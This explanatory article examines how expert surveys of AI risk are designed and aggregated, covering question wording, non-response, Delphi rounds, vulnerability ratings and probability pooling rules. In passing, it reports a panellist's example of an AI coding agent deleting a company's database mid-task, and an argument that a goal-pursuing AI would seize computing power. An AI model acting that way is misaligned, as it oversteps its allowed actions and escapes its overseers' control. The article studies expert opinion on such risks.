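Sampling error is small compared with the effect of wording. With 1,321 respondents and a standard deviation of 23 points, the 95% sampling interval around the mean of 16.2% runs from about 15% to 17.4%. This interval shows how much the mean might change if other similar researchers answered the same question. The other two wordings both produced means outside it.

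The medians are hard to interpret because many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in answers can double them. In 2023, 47% of the first group answered 10% or more and the median was 5%, while in the second group the share was 51% and the median was 10%. Portfolio reports that the median answer to the question about future AI advances rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and across all three wordings the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%.

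A fourth format gave a lower number. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome 9% on average. Assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, make extinction more likely, so the number may be lower because respondents had to leave room for the four other outcomes listed. This format can also raise the answer, because someone with no idea may split the 100% evenly and give each outcome 20%. The 272-expert study used this format for its five levels of severity, so its probabilities are not directly comparable with answers to a question that asks only about catastrophe.

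Existential risk appears less prominent when researchers answer an open question. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name disinformation first when unprompted.

Some changes in wording make no detectable difference to the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, reducing bias. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable.

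### A percentage or "1 in X"

The largest known effect of answer format comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of college graduates, published in 2023. Respondents estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller than 5%.

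The two versions differed in both format and examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Either could plausibly have affected the answers. Most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks a risk is tiny but real may write 1%. A list of very rare events may suggest that the answer should be very small too. At least one of the medians is badly wrong, but the result doesn't show which.

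Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on AI experts. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' technical knowledge and mathematical training may protect them to some extent. They add that people who had thought more about AI's social impacts gave higher probabilities of disaster, although one might expect such people to be more used to very small numbers. On the extinction questions, that group's median was 9%, against 5% for people who had thought little. But they may have thought more about the subject because they were already worried. The paper's appendix is also hard to follow on this point. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, but another table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more.

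The size of the error introduced by asking for percentages depends on which summary the researchers publish. Suppose nine of ten experts believe that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance and the tenth believes 20%. The mean is about 2%. If the nine all write 1% because a smaller percentage feels odd, the mean rises to 2.9%, but the median rises ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 1%. Organisers who expect very small answers can ask for both percentages and odds, or at least show each expert her answer converted into odds and ask whether she still means it.

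### What does "highly vulnerable" mean?

Experts with the same facts in mind may still choose different words, because they may interpret the words differently. One expert may call a sector "highly vulnerable" because it is worse off than most others, and another because a bad year could bankrupt firms in it. One may also be thinking of today's AI systems and another of those expected in 2030.

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, came across the same problem in 1951. He and his colleagues had agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, but when he asked them afterwards what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

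Researchers can print a range beside each probability word, as AI Impacts did when it asked whether AI systems in 2028 would be able to explain their decisions truthfully. "Unlikely" meant 10–40%, for example, and "very likely" meant more than 90%. This is harder with words that describe something other than probability. The same survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people chose these words because they thought a scenario was especially likely, especially disastrous or both. Vulnerability has the same problem, and it has no obvious unit.

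Anchoring vignettes are a partial remedy. Everyone rates the same short descriptions of invented cases before rating the real one, and researchers use those first ratings to work out how each person uses the scale. The method is unrelated to anchoring bias. In a 2004 paper, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used it to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, but the order reversed after the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings.

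For a panel on AI-assisted fraud, the two invented cases might be these:

- A small charity takes donations by cheque, and two people must sign every payment. Its staff use a chatbot only to draft letters.
- A payments company approves large transfers by telephone if the customer's voice sounds right. It makes no second check and could cover two weeks of losses.

Three experts rate the charity and the payments company, and then the banking sector, on the 272-expert study's scale of 1 to 5. The researchers replace each banking rating with a number showing where it falls relative to the same expert's ratings of the two cases: 1 if it is below the charity's rating, 2 if equal to it, 3 if between the two, 4 if equal to the payments company's rating and 5 if above it.

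| Expert | Charity | Payments company | Banking, as rated | Banking, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

On the raw ratings, Anna and Chloe agree that banking is "highly vulnerable" and Ben is less worried. But Chloe uses higher numbers for everything. After the adjustment, Anna and Ben agree that banks are about as vulnerable as the payments company, and Chloe thinks they are less vulnerable than it.

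The method assumes that each expert uses the scale in the same way for invented and real cases, and that all the experts understand the descriptions alike. If Ben assumes that the payments company has insurance and Anna doesn't, the adjustment will introduce an error. If an expert gives both cases the same rating, or rates the charity as more vulnerable, the researchers may have no clear position to assign. Vignettes also take time, since two for each of 24 risks would add 48 ratings to an already long questionnaire. Researchers could save time by using a few vignettes for the whole study, but they would have to check the plausible assumption that people who are severe about fraud are also severe about disinformation.

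### Who answers, and who doesn't

The choice of experts can matter as much as the wording. In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, the Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (generalists with very accurate records) | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
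| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The highest median is more than 12 times the lowest. The specialist groups were small and their intervals overlap, so the only clear difference is between the superforecasters and some of the specialists. But an organiser who invited only superforecasters would have published a very different number from one who invited only existential-risk specialists.

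Even when organisers invite a whole population, most of it may not reply. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Of those who took part in 2023, 47% gave extinction from AI advances a chance of 10% or more. The share among all researchers reached that year would be 7% if none of the non-responders would have answered that way, and 92% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but if non-responders were half as likely as responders to answer 10% or more, the share would be about 27%, and no one could detect this from the answers alone.

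Non-response probably raises estimates of AI risk, because people who worry about a subject have more reason to answer a questionnaire about it. AI Impacts tried to limit the effect by paying participants $50 and describing the survey only as being about the future of AI progress. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand its method.

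Her team did look for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't. Using public information, the researchers compared random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among the responders as among the non-responders.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as researchers in general.
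- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers in general.

Most differences between groups of respondents seem to have had little effect on the results. Respondents in industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, and seniority made little difference. Region mattered more. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America, and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier. Missing some people who took their first degree in Asia would have made the survey's results slightly less alarming, if it had any effect.

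This is better evidence than most surveys offer, but it shows only that the non-responders had similar careers, and their opinions could still differ. Grace and colleagues also note that only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which makes it unlikely that campaigners dominated the sample. A more direct test would be to pick a few dozen non-responders at random, pursue them with phone calls and a larger payment, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents.

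These comparisons exclude anyone who was never invited to take the survey. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. Company leaders expect faster progress than the typical expert does. If their staff do too, underrepresenting those staff makes the survey's dates too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about what their field can achieve. That would make the dates too early, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

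### Volunteers and friends of friends

Many organisers recruit panels without a mailing list. Some put out an open call and let people nominate themselves. Others use snowball recruitment, in which each expert suggests more experts. Both methods are cheap and can reach people who don't publish, but the organisers usually can't calculate a response rate because they don't know how many people saw the call or could have been recommended.

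Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another puts it at no less than 10%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade itself says the sample isn't representative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are useful for hearing the arguments, but an average of the 12 people's estimates would be a very poor guide to what AI company staff believe.

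Self-nomination probably raises ratings of AI risk for the same reason as non-response, but more strongly. With snowball recruitment, the direction of the bias depends on where the organisers begin, because researchers tend to recommend people whose work they respect, and those people often agree with them. Starting with AI safety researchers is likely to produce a panel that is more worried than the profession as a whole, and starting with product managers is likely to produce one that is less worried. Either panel will probably look more united than the profession is. Starting several chains in different places and limiting how many names each person may suggest reduces these biases but doesn't remove them.

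### Rating one's own field

Organisers often let experts rate only the risks they know best, so that a specialist in computer security does not have to guess about labour markets. This is sensible for judging a single risk, but it makes it harder to rank risks against one another because a different group of people has rated each one.

People may also choose a specialty because they think it is important, or come to think so after years of working on it. Suppose that security specialists rate cyberattacks at 4 and discrimination at 3, while discrimination researchers do the reverse. If everyone rates both risks, the two tie at 3.5. If everyone rates only their own, the risks tie at 4, and both look more serious. Now suppose that the discrimination researchers are more cautious and give every risk one point less, so they rate discrimination at 3 and cyberattacks at 2. If everyone rates only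 their own field, cyberattacks come out one point ahead, although each group considers its own subject one point more serious than the other.

The 2022 tournament fits this pattern loosely, since experts on existential risk gave the highest median for extinction from AI. But they may also have known more about it, and the medians don't show how much of the difference comes from knowledge and how much from professional habit. Organisers can learn more by having every expert also rate two or three risks outside their field. These extra ratings show whether specialists rate the risks in their own field higher than outsiders do, and whether some groups rate every risk higher.

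## What did the 272-expert study ask, and what did it find about vulnerability?

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round online Delphi survey between September and November 2025. They asked experts how much harm each AI risk could do, which people and organisations it threatens most, and who is responsible for dealing with it. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes the study as a working paper.

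### Who was on the panel

The researchers recruited experts in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and professional referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also posted a public form for self-nomination and approached people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. About 109 of the 272 experts (40%) therefore presumably came through the form and the networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves may be more worried about AI than other experts.

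Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI lab, safety organisation or think tank) or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The first condition was met by 99% of them and the second by 85%. The panel came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe, and only five people were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Nine worked for leading AI developers, 12 for governments and 102 at universities.

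The paper lists 188 authors, many of whom also served on the panel, according to MIT. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where two of the authors work, funded the study. MIT says the bank reviewed the design but did not influence how the researchers collected, analysed or reported the data. MIT Sloan adds that the experts answered anonymously and that no author with competing interests helped to design the study or analyse its findings. These precautions are sensible, but panellists who are also authors still have some interest in results that attract attention.

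Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. Only the question about their top three concerns went to all the experts.

### One rating for exposure and sensitivity

For each risk, experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors on the five-level scale, or chose "don't know". They gave a single rating covering both exposure and sensitivity, which the instructions defined separately. An expert who knew about eight risks had 168 vulnerability ratings to make, and rating exposure and sensitivity separately would have doubled that.

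The experts' written comments show that they combined the two parts in different ways. The typical panellist rated AI users "highly vulnerable" to attacks on AI systems. One expert objected that users would be harmed by such attacks but were not exposed to them, because attackers target developers and deployers. Another argued that regulators can't be vulnerable to a failure of governance, since they are the ones who failed. A third, commenting on inequality, asked the other panellists to interpret vulnerability as harm suffered rather than harm caused.

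One expert's comment closely matches the earlier example of the bank and the loan applicant. The expert rated a bank that uses biased AI "highly vulnerable" and the person it refuses "extremely vulnerable", and asked the researchers to add a category for that person. The survey already had one, "affected stakeholder", but the expert evidently didn't realise that it covered the applicant.

### What the experts saw between rounds

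In the first round, experts could give reasons for their ratings. Before each later round, the researchers showed them bar charts of the group's answers and the anonymized comments, with an AI-written summary above them. For example, the summary for the risk that AI pursues its own goals included the views of both the experts who expected serious harm and those who thought AI has no goals.

One panellist quoted the second view from the summary and disputed it, arguing that an AI coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a task is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense, even if it doesn't form goals as a person does. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panels showed how a summary can push an outlier towards the group, but the experts in this study could at least check the summary against the original comments.

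Some experts changed their ratings and explained why. One had rated education "minimally vulnerable" to failures involving several interacting AI systems, but raised this to "highly vulnerable" after reading the comments, pointing out that schools now use AI for tutoring, grading and supervising exams, and hold sensitive records. Others kept their ratings. An expert who considered every kind of actor at least highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

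The survey filled in each expert's previous answers at the start of a new round. This saved a lot of work, but it meant that only changing an answer took effort. An unchanged rating could therefore reflect either conviction or a lack of time. The pre-filled answers probably reduced the pressure to conform but also made experts less likely to reconsider.

Neither the paper nor its supplement tabulates how far the ratings moved between rounds. Saeri and colleagues give an address for their data on OSF, a public repository for research files. Other researchers could measure the movement if the data include answers from each round.

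### The most vulnerable actors

| Actor | Definition | Usual median rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | Rely on AI systems without changing them much | 4–5 |
| Affected stakeholders | Are indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs | 4–5 |
| General-purpose AI developers | Create models that others can adapt to many uses | 3–4 |
| Specialised AI developers | Build AI for particular applications or industries | 3–4 |
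| AI infrastructure providers | Supply computing power, cloud services or data | 2 |

The other two kinds of actor were deployers, which put AI into products and services, and governance actors, such as regulators and standards bodies.

The panel rated users and affected stakeholders as highly vulnerable to nearly all the risks. This is partly because of the definitions, since an affected stakeholder is by definition someone whom AI affects, and many of the 24 risks are harms to ordinary people, such as discrimination or loss of privacy.

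The low rating for infrastructure providers is more informative, because the panel could reasonably have concluded otherwise. These companies supply much of what AI systems run on, yet the experts thought them largely insulated from harm. The exceptions were environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems, and dangerous capabilities. Some panellists thought the others were underestimating the danger. One rated infrastructure providers "extremely vulnerable" to AI that pursues its own goals, arguing that such a system would gain a great advantage by taking control of computing power. Saeri and colleagues also concede that the category combines suppliers of data with suppliers of computing power, whose vulnerabilities differ.

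The middling ratings for developers mainly reflect the chance of lawsuits, damaged reputations and action by regulators. The same scale can therefore cover both a citizen harmed by AI and a company sued for causing the harm, although a rating of 4 means something quite different for each.

MIT's *Delphi findings*, a results page on the project's website, explains that the vulnerability ratings concern who is likely to be affected, not who should act. The experts rated responsibility separately, and the groups came out in a very different order. General-purpose developers and governance actors usually received medians of 4 to 5, while affected stakeholders received 2 to 3. MIT compares this to aviation, where passengers are most vulnerable to a crash but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one.

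Comparisons between actors are more reliable than comparisons between risks, because largely the same experts rated all seven kinds of actor for any one risk, while different groups of experts rated different risks. If some experts gave unusually high ratings, they would tend to raise every actor's rating and leave the order much the same.

### The most vulnerable sectors

Across all the risks, the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. The information sector had median ratings of 4 to 5 for risks including disinformation and loss of privacy. National security received similar ratings for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. For finance, the experts were most concerned about fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI.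 Hotels and food services, agriculture and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment generally received ratings of 2 to 3.

MIT Sloan calls the first sector "Information Technology", but the definition shown to the experts covered publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. IT consultants belonged to a different sector, professional and technical services. A newspaper is therefore a better example of the "information" sector than a software consultancy, which helps explain the sector's high ratings for disinformation.

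At the low end of the ranking, "Accommodation, Food, and Other Services" covered hotels and hair salons as well as charities and religious organisations. According to two comments, this made the sector more vulnerable than the panel thought. One cited a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised personal data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including some separated from their families by war. The panel's rating may be right for hotels but too low for charities.

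The experts also had to know about AI risks, but they didn't need to know about the sectors. A specialist in interpreting AI models could rate the vulnerability of farms or estate agents without having worked with either, though they could also answer "don't know". One panellist rated real estate much higher than the others did, because large sums change hands, communication is often poor and fraudsters have already sold houses they didn't own. The ratings are probably most useful for identifying where AI risks deserve closer study. A bank or hospital would still need people who know its operations to judge how vulnerable it is.

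### How the study asked about severity

Experts answered the severity question with probabilities instead of levels. For each risk, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. For example, one expert on discrimination gave 70 points to substantial harm and 30 to severe harm. A less certain expert could have spread the points more widely, which the vulnerability scale didn't allow.

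Everyone did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumed that governments and organisations would add no new AI-specific precautions, while "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In the second scenario, the expert on discrimination lowered the points for substantial harm to 60 and for severe harm to 20.

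Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 on the 1-to-5 scale. The average probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, to the 12% quoted earlier. For competition between AI developers or states, it also fell by about 10 points, to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, which had the fewest raters.

Saeri and colleagues kept the scenario descriptions short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts' answers. They admit that experts may have imagined different policies as a result, and the experts' comments suggest they did. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert attributed much of the improvement to slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic security. Another expected pragmatic measures to reduce the same risk only slightly.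 Slowing AI progress is a much larger intervention than most people would take "pragmatic" to mean.

The fall in severity is therefore weak evidence about what any particular policy would achieve. The researchers add that the largest reductions may have been where experts saw the best remedies, or where the original probabilities had the most room to fall. One panellist noticed that their own answers had shifted by about 5 points and wondered how much of the shift came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

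### Comparing deaths, money and democracy

To make the severity levels comparable, the researchers gave examples for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were as follows:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
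| Substantial | 1–99 deaths | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Saeri and colleagues recognise that the examples within a level may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they class as catastrophic, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. The financial scale also has a gap. Catastrophic losses originally began at $10 billion, but the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion during a pilot test with six experts, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. A loss of $50 billion therefore has no level, and one panellist asked where to put it.

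Ordinary economic change can count as catastrophic under the financial thresholds. The same panellist pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. That loss would count as catastrophic even if AI had made society as a whole much richer. Another panellist asked whether to count all harm associated with AI or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it.

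Experts also seem to have disagreed about whether to add up many small losses. One panellist judged that AI-assisted scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. If such losses are added up, they would pass $100 billion within five years, and catastrophic harm from fraud is almost certain. Another expert, apparently imagining a single disaster, gave even severe harm from fraud only a 5% chance, citing the possibility that criminals might manipulate someone with access to a hospital or power grid. An average of their answers would be hard to interpret.

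### Other limits, and the missing AI systems

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk because they thought generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to distinguish 24 technical risks. They accept that specialists may be less well calibrated and may be particularly worried about the risks they work on. That caution applies most directly to the probabilities of catastrophe. For vulnerability, the more immediate problem is that some categories are very broad. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both national programmes to build autonomous weapons and a lone criminal using an ordinary chatbot, and a rating doesn't show which the expert had in mind.

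The study also included "AI welfare and rights", the risk of mistreating AI systems that may be able to suffer. The researchers collected ratings for it but left them out of the main figures. None of the seven kinds of actor was an AI system, so experts could rate only how vulnerable people and organisations were. Some experts took the question to be about harm to AI systems, and others about harm to humans. One expert rated only general-purpose developers above "not at all vulnerable", reasoning that they would be responsible for having created a conscious machine.

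The researchers warn readers not to take the low ratings as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant, and they report the data in the supplement. But they still count AI welfare in their totals, including in their statement that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even with pragmatic mitigations.

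## How are many judgements turned into one number?

The 272-expert study summarised its vulnerability ratings with medians and its severity estimates with means. Both are ways to aggregate, or pool, many experts' answers into one. The choice of method can determine which of two sectors ranks as more vulnerable, and whether a panel appears to consider a catastrophe very unlikely or quite possible.

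### Medians and means of ratings

Suppose that 100 experts rate two sectors on the study's scale of 1 to 5:

| Sector | Ratings | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 experts choose 2 and 55 choose 4 | 4 | 3.1 |
| B | 60 experts choose 3 and 40 choose 5 | 3 | 3.8 |

Sector A is more vulnerable by the median, and sector B is more vulnerable by the mean.

The mean depends on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Calculating a mean of 3.8 assumes that the step from "moderately" to "highly" vulnerable is as large as the step from "highly" to "extremely". If the researchers believed instead that the step from "moderately" to "highly" was much larger, they might number the five levels 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10. The order of the levels and the experts' ratings would be the same, but the mean would be 5.4 for A and 5.2 for B, putting A ahead. The medians would still be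 "highly" for A and "moderately" for B.

The median avoids this assumption but doesn't reflect much of the detail in the experts' ratings. B's median would still be 3 if the 40 experts who chose "extremely vulnerable" had chosen "moderately vulnerable" instead. When a panel is divided, a few different ratings can also change the median sharply. If six of the 55 experts who gave A a 4 had given it a 2, A's median would fall from 4 to 2, while its mean would fall from 3.1 to about 3.0.

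A third method uses every answer but relies only on the order of the levels. The researchers draw one rating of A and one of B at random and note which is higher. B's rating is higher 67% of the time and A's 33%, even though A has the higher median. The researchers still have to assume that different experts mean the same thing by the same word.

The average severity scores in the 272-expert study are also calculated as if the levels were equally spaced. An expert's score rises by 0.1 whether she moves ten points from "negligible" to "minor" or from "severe" to "catastrophic". In the study's examples of physical harm, the first move is from minor injuries to serious ones, and the second is from up to a million deaths to more than a million.

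### Four ways to combine probabilities

Probabilities do have fixed distances between them, so averaging them makes sense, but there are several ways to do it. The table uses the example of five experts who put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. In it, p is an expert's probability, o is that probability expressed as odds, p/(1 − p), and w is the expert's weight. The weights add up to 1 and each is 1/5 here, although some organisers give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions.

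| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₅p₅ | 12.8% |
| Median | The middle answer | 2% |
| Trimmed mean | The mean after dropping the highest and lowest answers | 4.3% |
| Logarithmic pool | Pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × o₅^w₅ | 4.5% |

With equal weights, the linear pool is the ordinary mean and the logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate the logarithmic pool, the organisers convert the five answers to odds, which are about 0.0101, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. They multiply these and take the fifth root, which is 0.047. Converting back to a probability gives 0.047/1.047, or 4.5%.

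The highest of the four results is more than six times the lowest. The expert who said 50% accounts for 10 of the 12.8 points in the mean. Changing one answer at a time shows which answers each rule is sensitive to:

| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 2% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 20.8% | 2% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
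| One 1% becomes 0.001% | 12.6% | 2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

A high answer can change the mean a lot, but a tiny one hardly changes it. Both affect the logarithmic pool, and a tiny answer can dominate it. If one of five experts answers 0%, the pooled probability is zero even if the other four answer 50%. Organisers who use the logarithmic pool therefore need to decide beforehand how to handle zeros, and to remember how much the answer format can affect small probabilities.

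### What each rule keeps and breaks

Statisticians and philosophers often judge pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early results, and *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew) is a recent survey. No rule that produces a single probability has every property on the usual lists.

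In a linear pool, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that event. According to Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, this protects a panel from manipulation, because nobody can change the panel's answer about snow by adding a question about hail. If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pooling rules that have this property and also return the experts' shared opinion whenever they agree on everything.

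Logarithmic pooling can change a probability that all the experts agree on. Suppose two experts both give catastrophic harm a 10% chance. One gives severe harm 80% and anything milder 10%, and the other does the reverse. If the organisers pool all three outcomes logarithmically, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 15%. The experts' disagreement about the other two outcomes lowers the pooled figures for those outcomes, and the rule then scales all three figures up so that they add to 100%. If the organisers ask only whether there will be a catastrophe, the same rule gives 10%. This would be a drawback for a study like the 272-expert one, in which experts spread their points over five levels.

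Medians have a different problem when there are several outcomes, because they may not add up to 100%. If three experts each give 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, and the medians add up to 30%.

The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose the five experts learn of an incident that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds by four. The organisers can pool the updated answers, or pool the old answers and update the result. The logarithmic pool gives 15.8% either way. The linear pool gives 25% if updating comes first and 37% if pooling comes first, so the published figure would depend on whether the news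 broke before or after the survey closed. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under certain conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule.

Elkin and Pettigrew question whether a pooling rule should have this property. If two people start out equally credible and one thought the news much more likely than the other did, that person made the better prediction and arguably deserves more weight. The linear pool gives exactly this extra weight when the organisers pool first and update afterwards. In the five-expert panel, the expert who said 50% had expected the incident most. Raising her weight from 20% to 36% and then pooling the updated answers gives the 37%, so there is a sensible explanation for the gap between 25% and 37%.

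The linear pool also gives inconsistent results in risk models that multiply the probabilities of several steps, because the result depends on whether the experts' answers are averaged before or after multiplying. Suppose an attack needs two steps to succeed, and two experts both think the steps are independent. One expert gives each step a 10% chance and the other gives each step 50%. Averaging the answers for each step and then multiplying gives 30% × 30% = 9%. Multiplying each expert's own two answers and then averaging gives (1% + 25%)/2 = 13%. The second figure is higher because the expert who is more pessimistic about one step is also more pessimistic about the other, and averaging each step separately ignores this.

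### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Suppose two experts forecast events that happen half of the time. Each has a private source that is right 80% of the time, and the two sources make their mistakes independently. Each expert therefore says either 80% or 20%, and both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the event happens with probability

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

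because two independent sources are rarely wrong at the same time. The mean, however, is only 80%. It is underconfident, meaning too close to 50%, although neither expert is. The median and the logarithmic pool also give 80%, so changing to one of those rules wouldn't help.

In 2010, the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that if calibrated forecasts differ from each other, any weighted average of them, known as a linear pool, is uncalibrated. They also proposed a correction, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, calls the beta-transformed linear pool. The correction adjusts the weighted average with a curve that has two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the curve changes nothing. If they are equal and greater than 1, it pushes the probability away from 50%.

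Researchers need past forecasts with known outcomes to choose α and β. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates them from training data. This is easy in weather forecasting, where outcomes are soon known, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

A simpler correction, known as extremising, has only one parameter. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

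t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the pooled probability and a is the amount of extremising. In terms of odds, the formula raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2, odds of 4 become 16, so the 80% in the two-expert example becomes the correct 94%.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why averaged probabilities tend to need moving away from 50%. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 90%, an expert can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. They don't pull the median in the same way. The second reason applies to the median too. Experts who know they are missing information sensibly give less extreme answers, but the group as a whole may have the information that each member lacks.

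They tested the correction on 80 two-option questions about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they divided the forecasters into those who rated their own expertise higher and those who rated it lower. They then found the value of a that gave the best Brier score:

| Forecasters and rule | Best value of a | Brier score without extremising | Brier score with it |
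|---|---|---|---|
| Higher expertise, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Higher expertise, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Lower expertise, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Lower expertise, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both reasons. The mean needed more extremising than the median, and forecasts from people who thought they knew less needed more than forecasts from people who thought they knew more. Surprisingly, the less expert group scored better after the correction. But Baron and colleagues chose each value of *a* after they knew how the questions had turned out, and measured the improvement on the same questions, so the gains are larger than a forecaster could expect on new ones. They present the results as an illustration.

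Extremising treats the experts' answers as separate pieces of evidence, so it overcorrects when they rest on the same evidence. If the two experts who said 80% had used the same source, the event would happen 80% of the time and the corrected figure of 94% would be far too high. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a model in which the best amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Specialists in AI risk read many of the same papers, and a Delphi survey that circulates everyone's reasons increases the overlap, so there is less reason to extremise its result. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also considers when an average should move back towards the middle.

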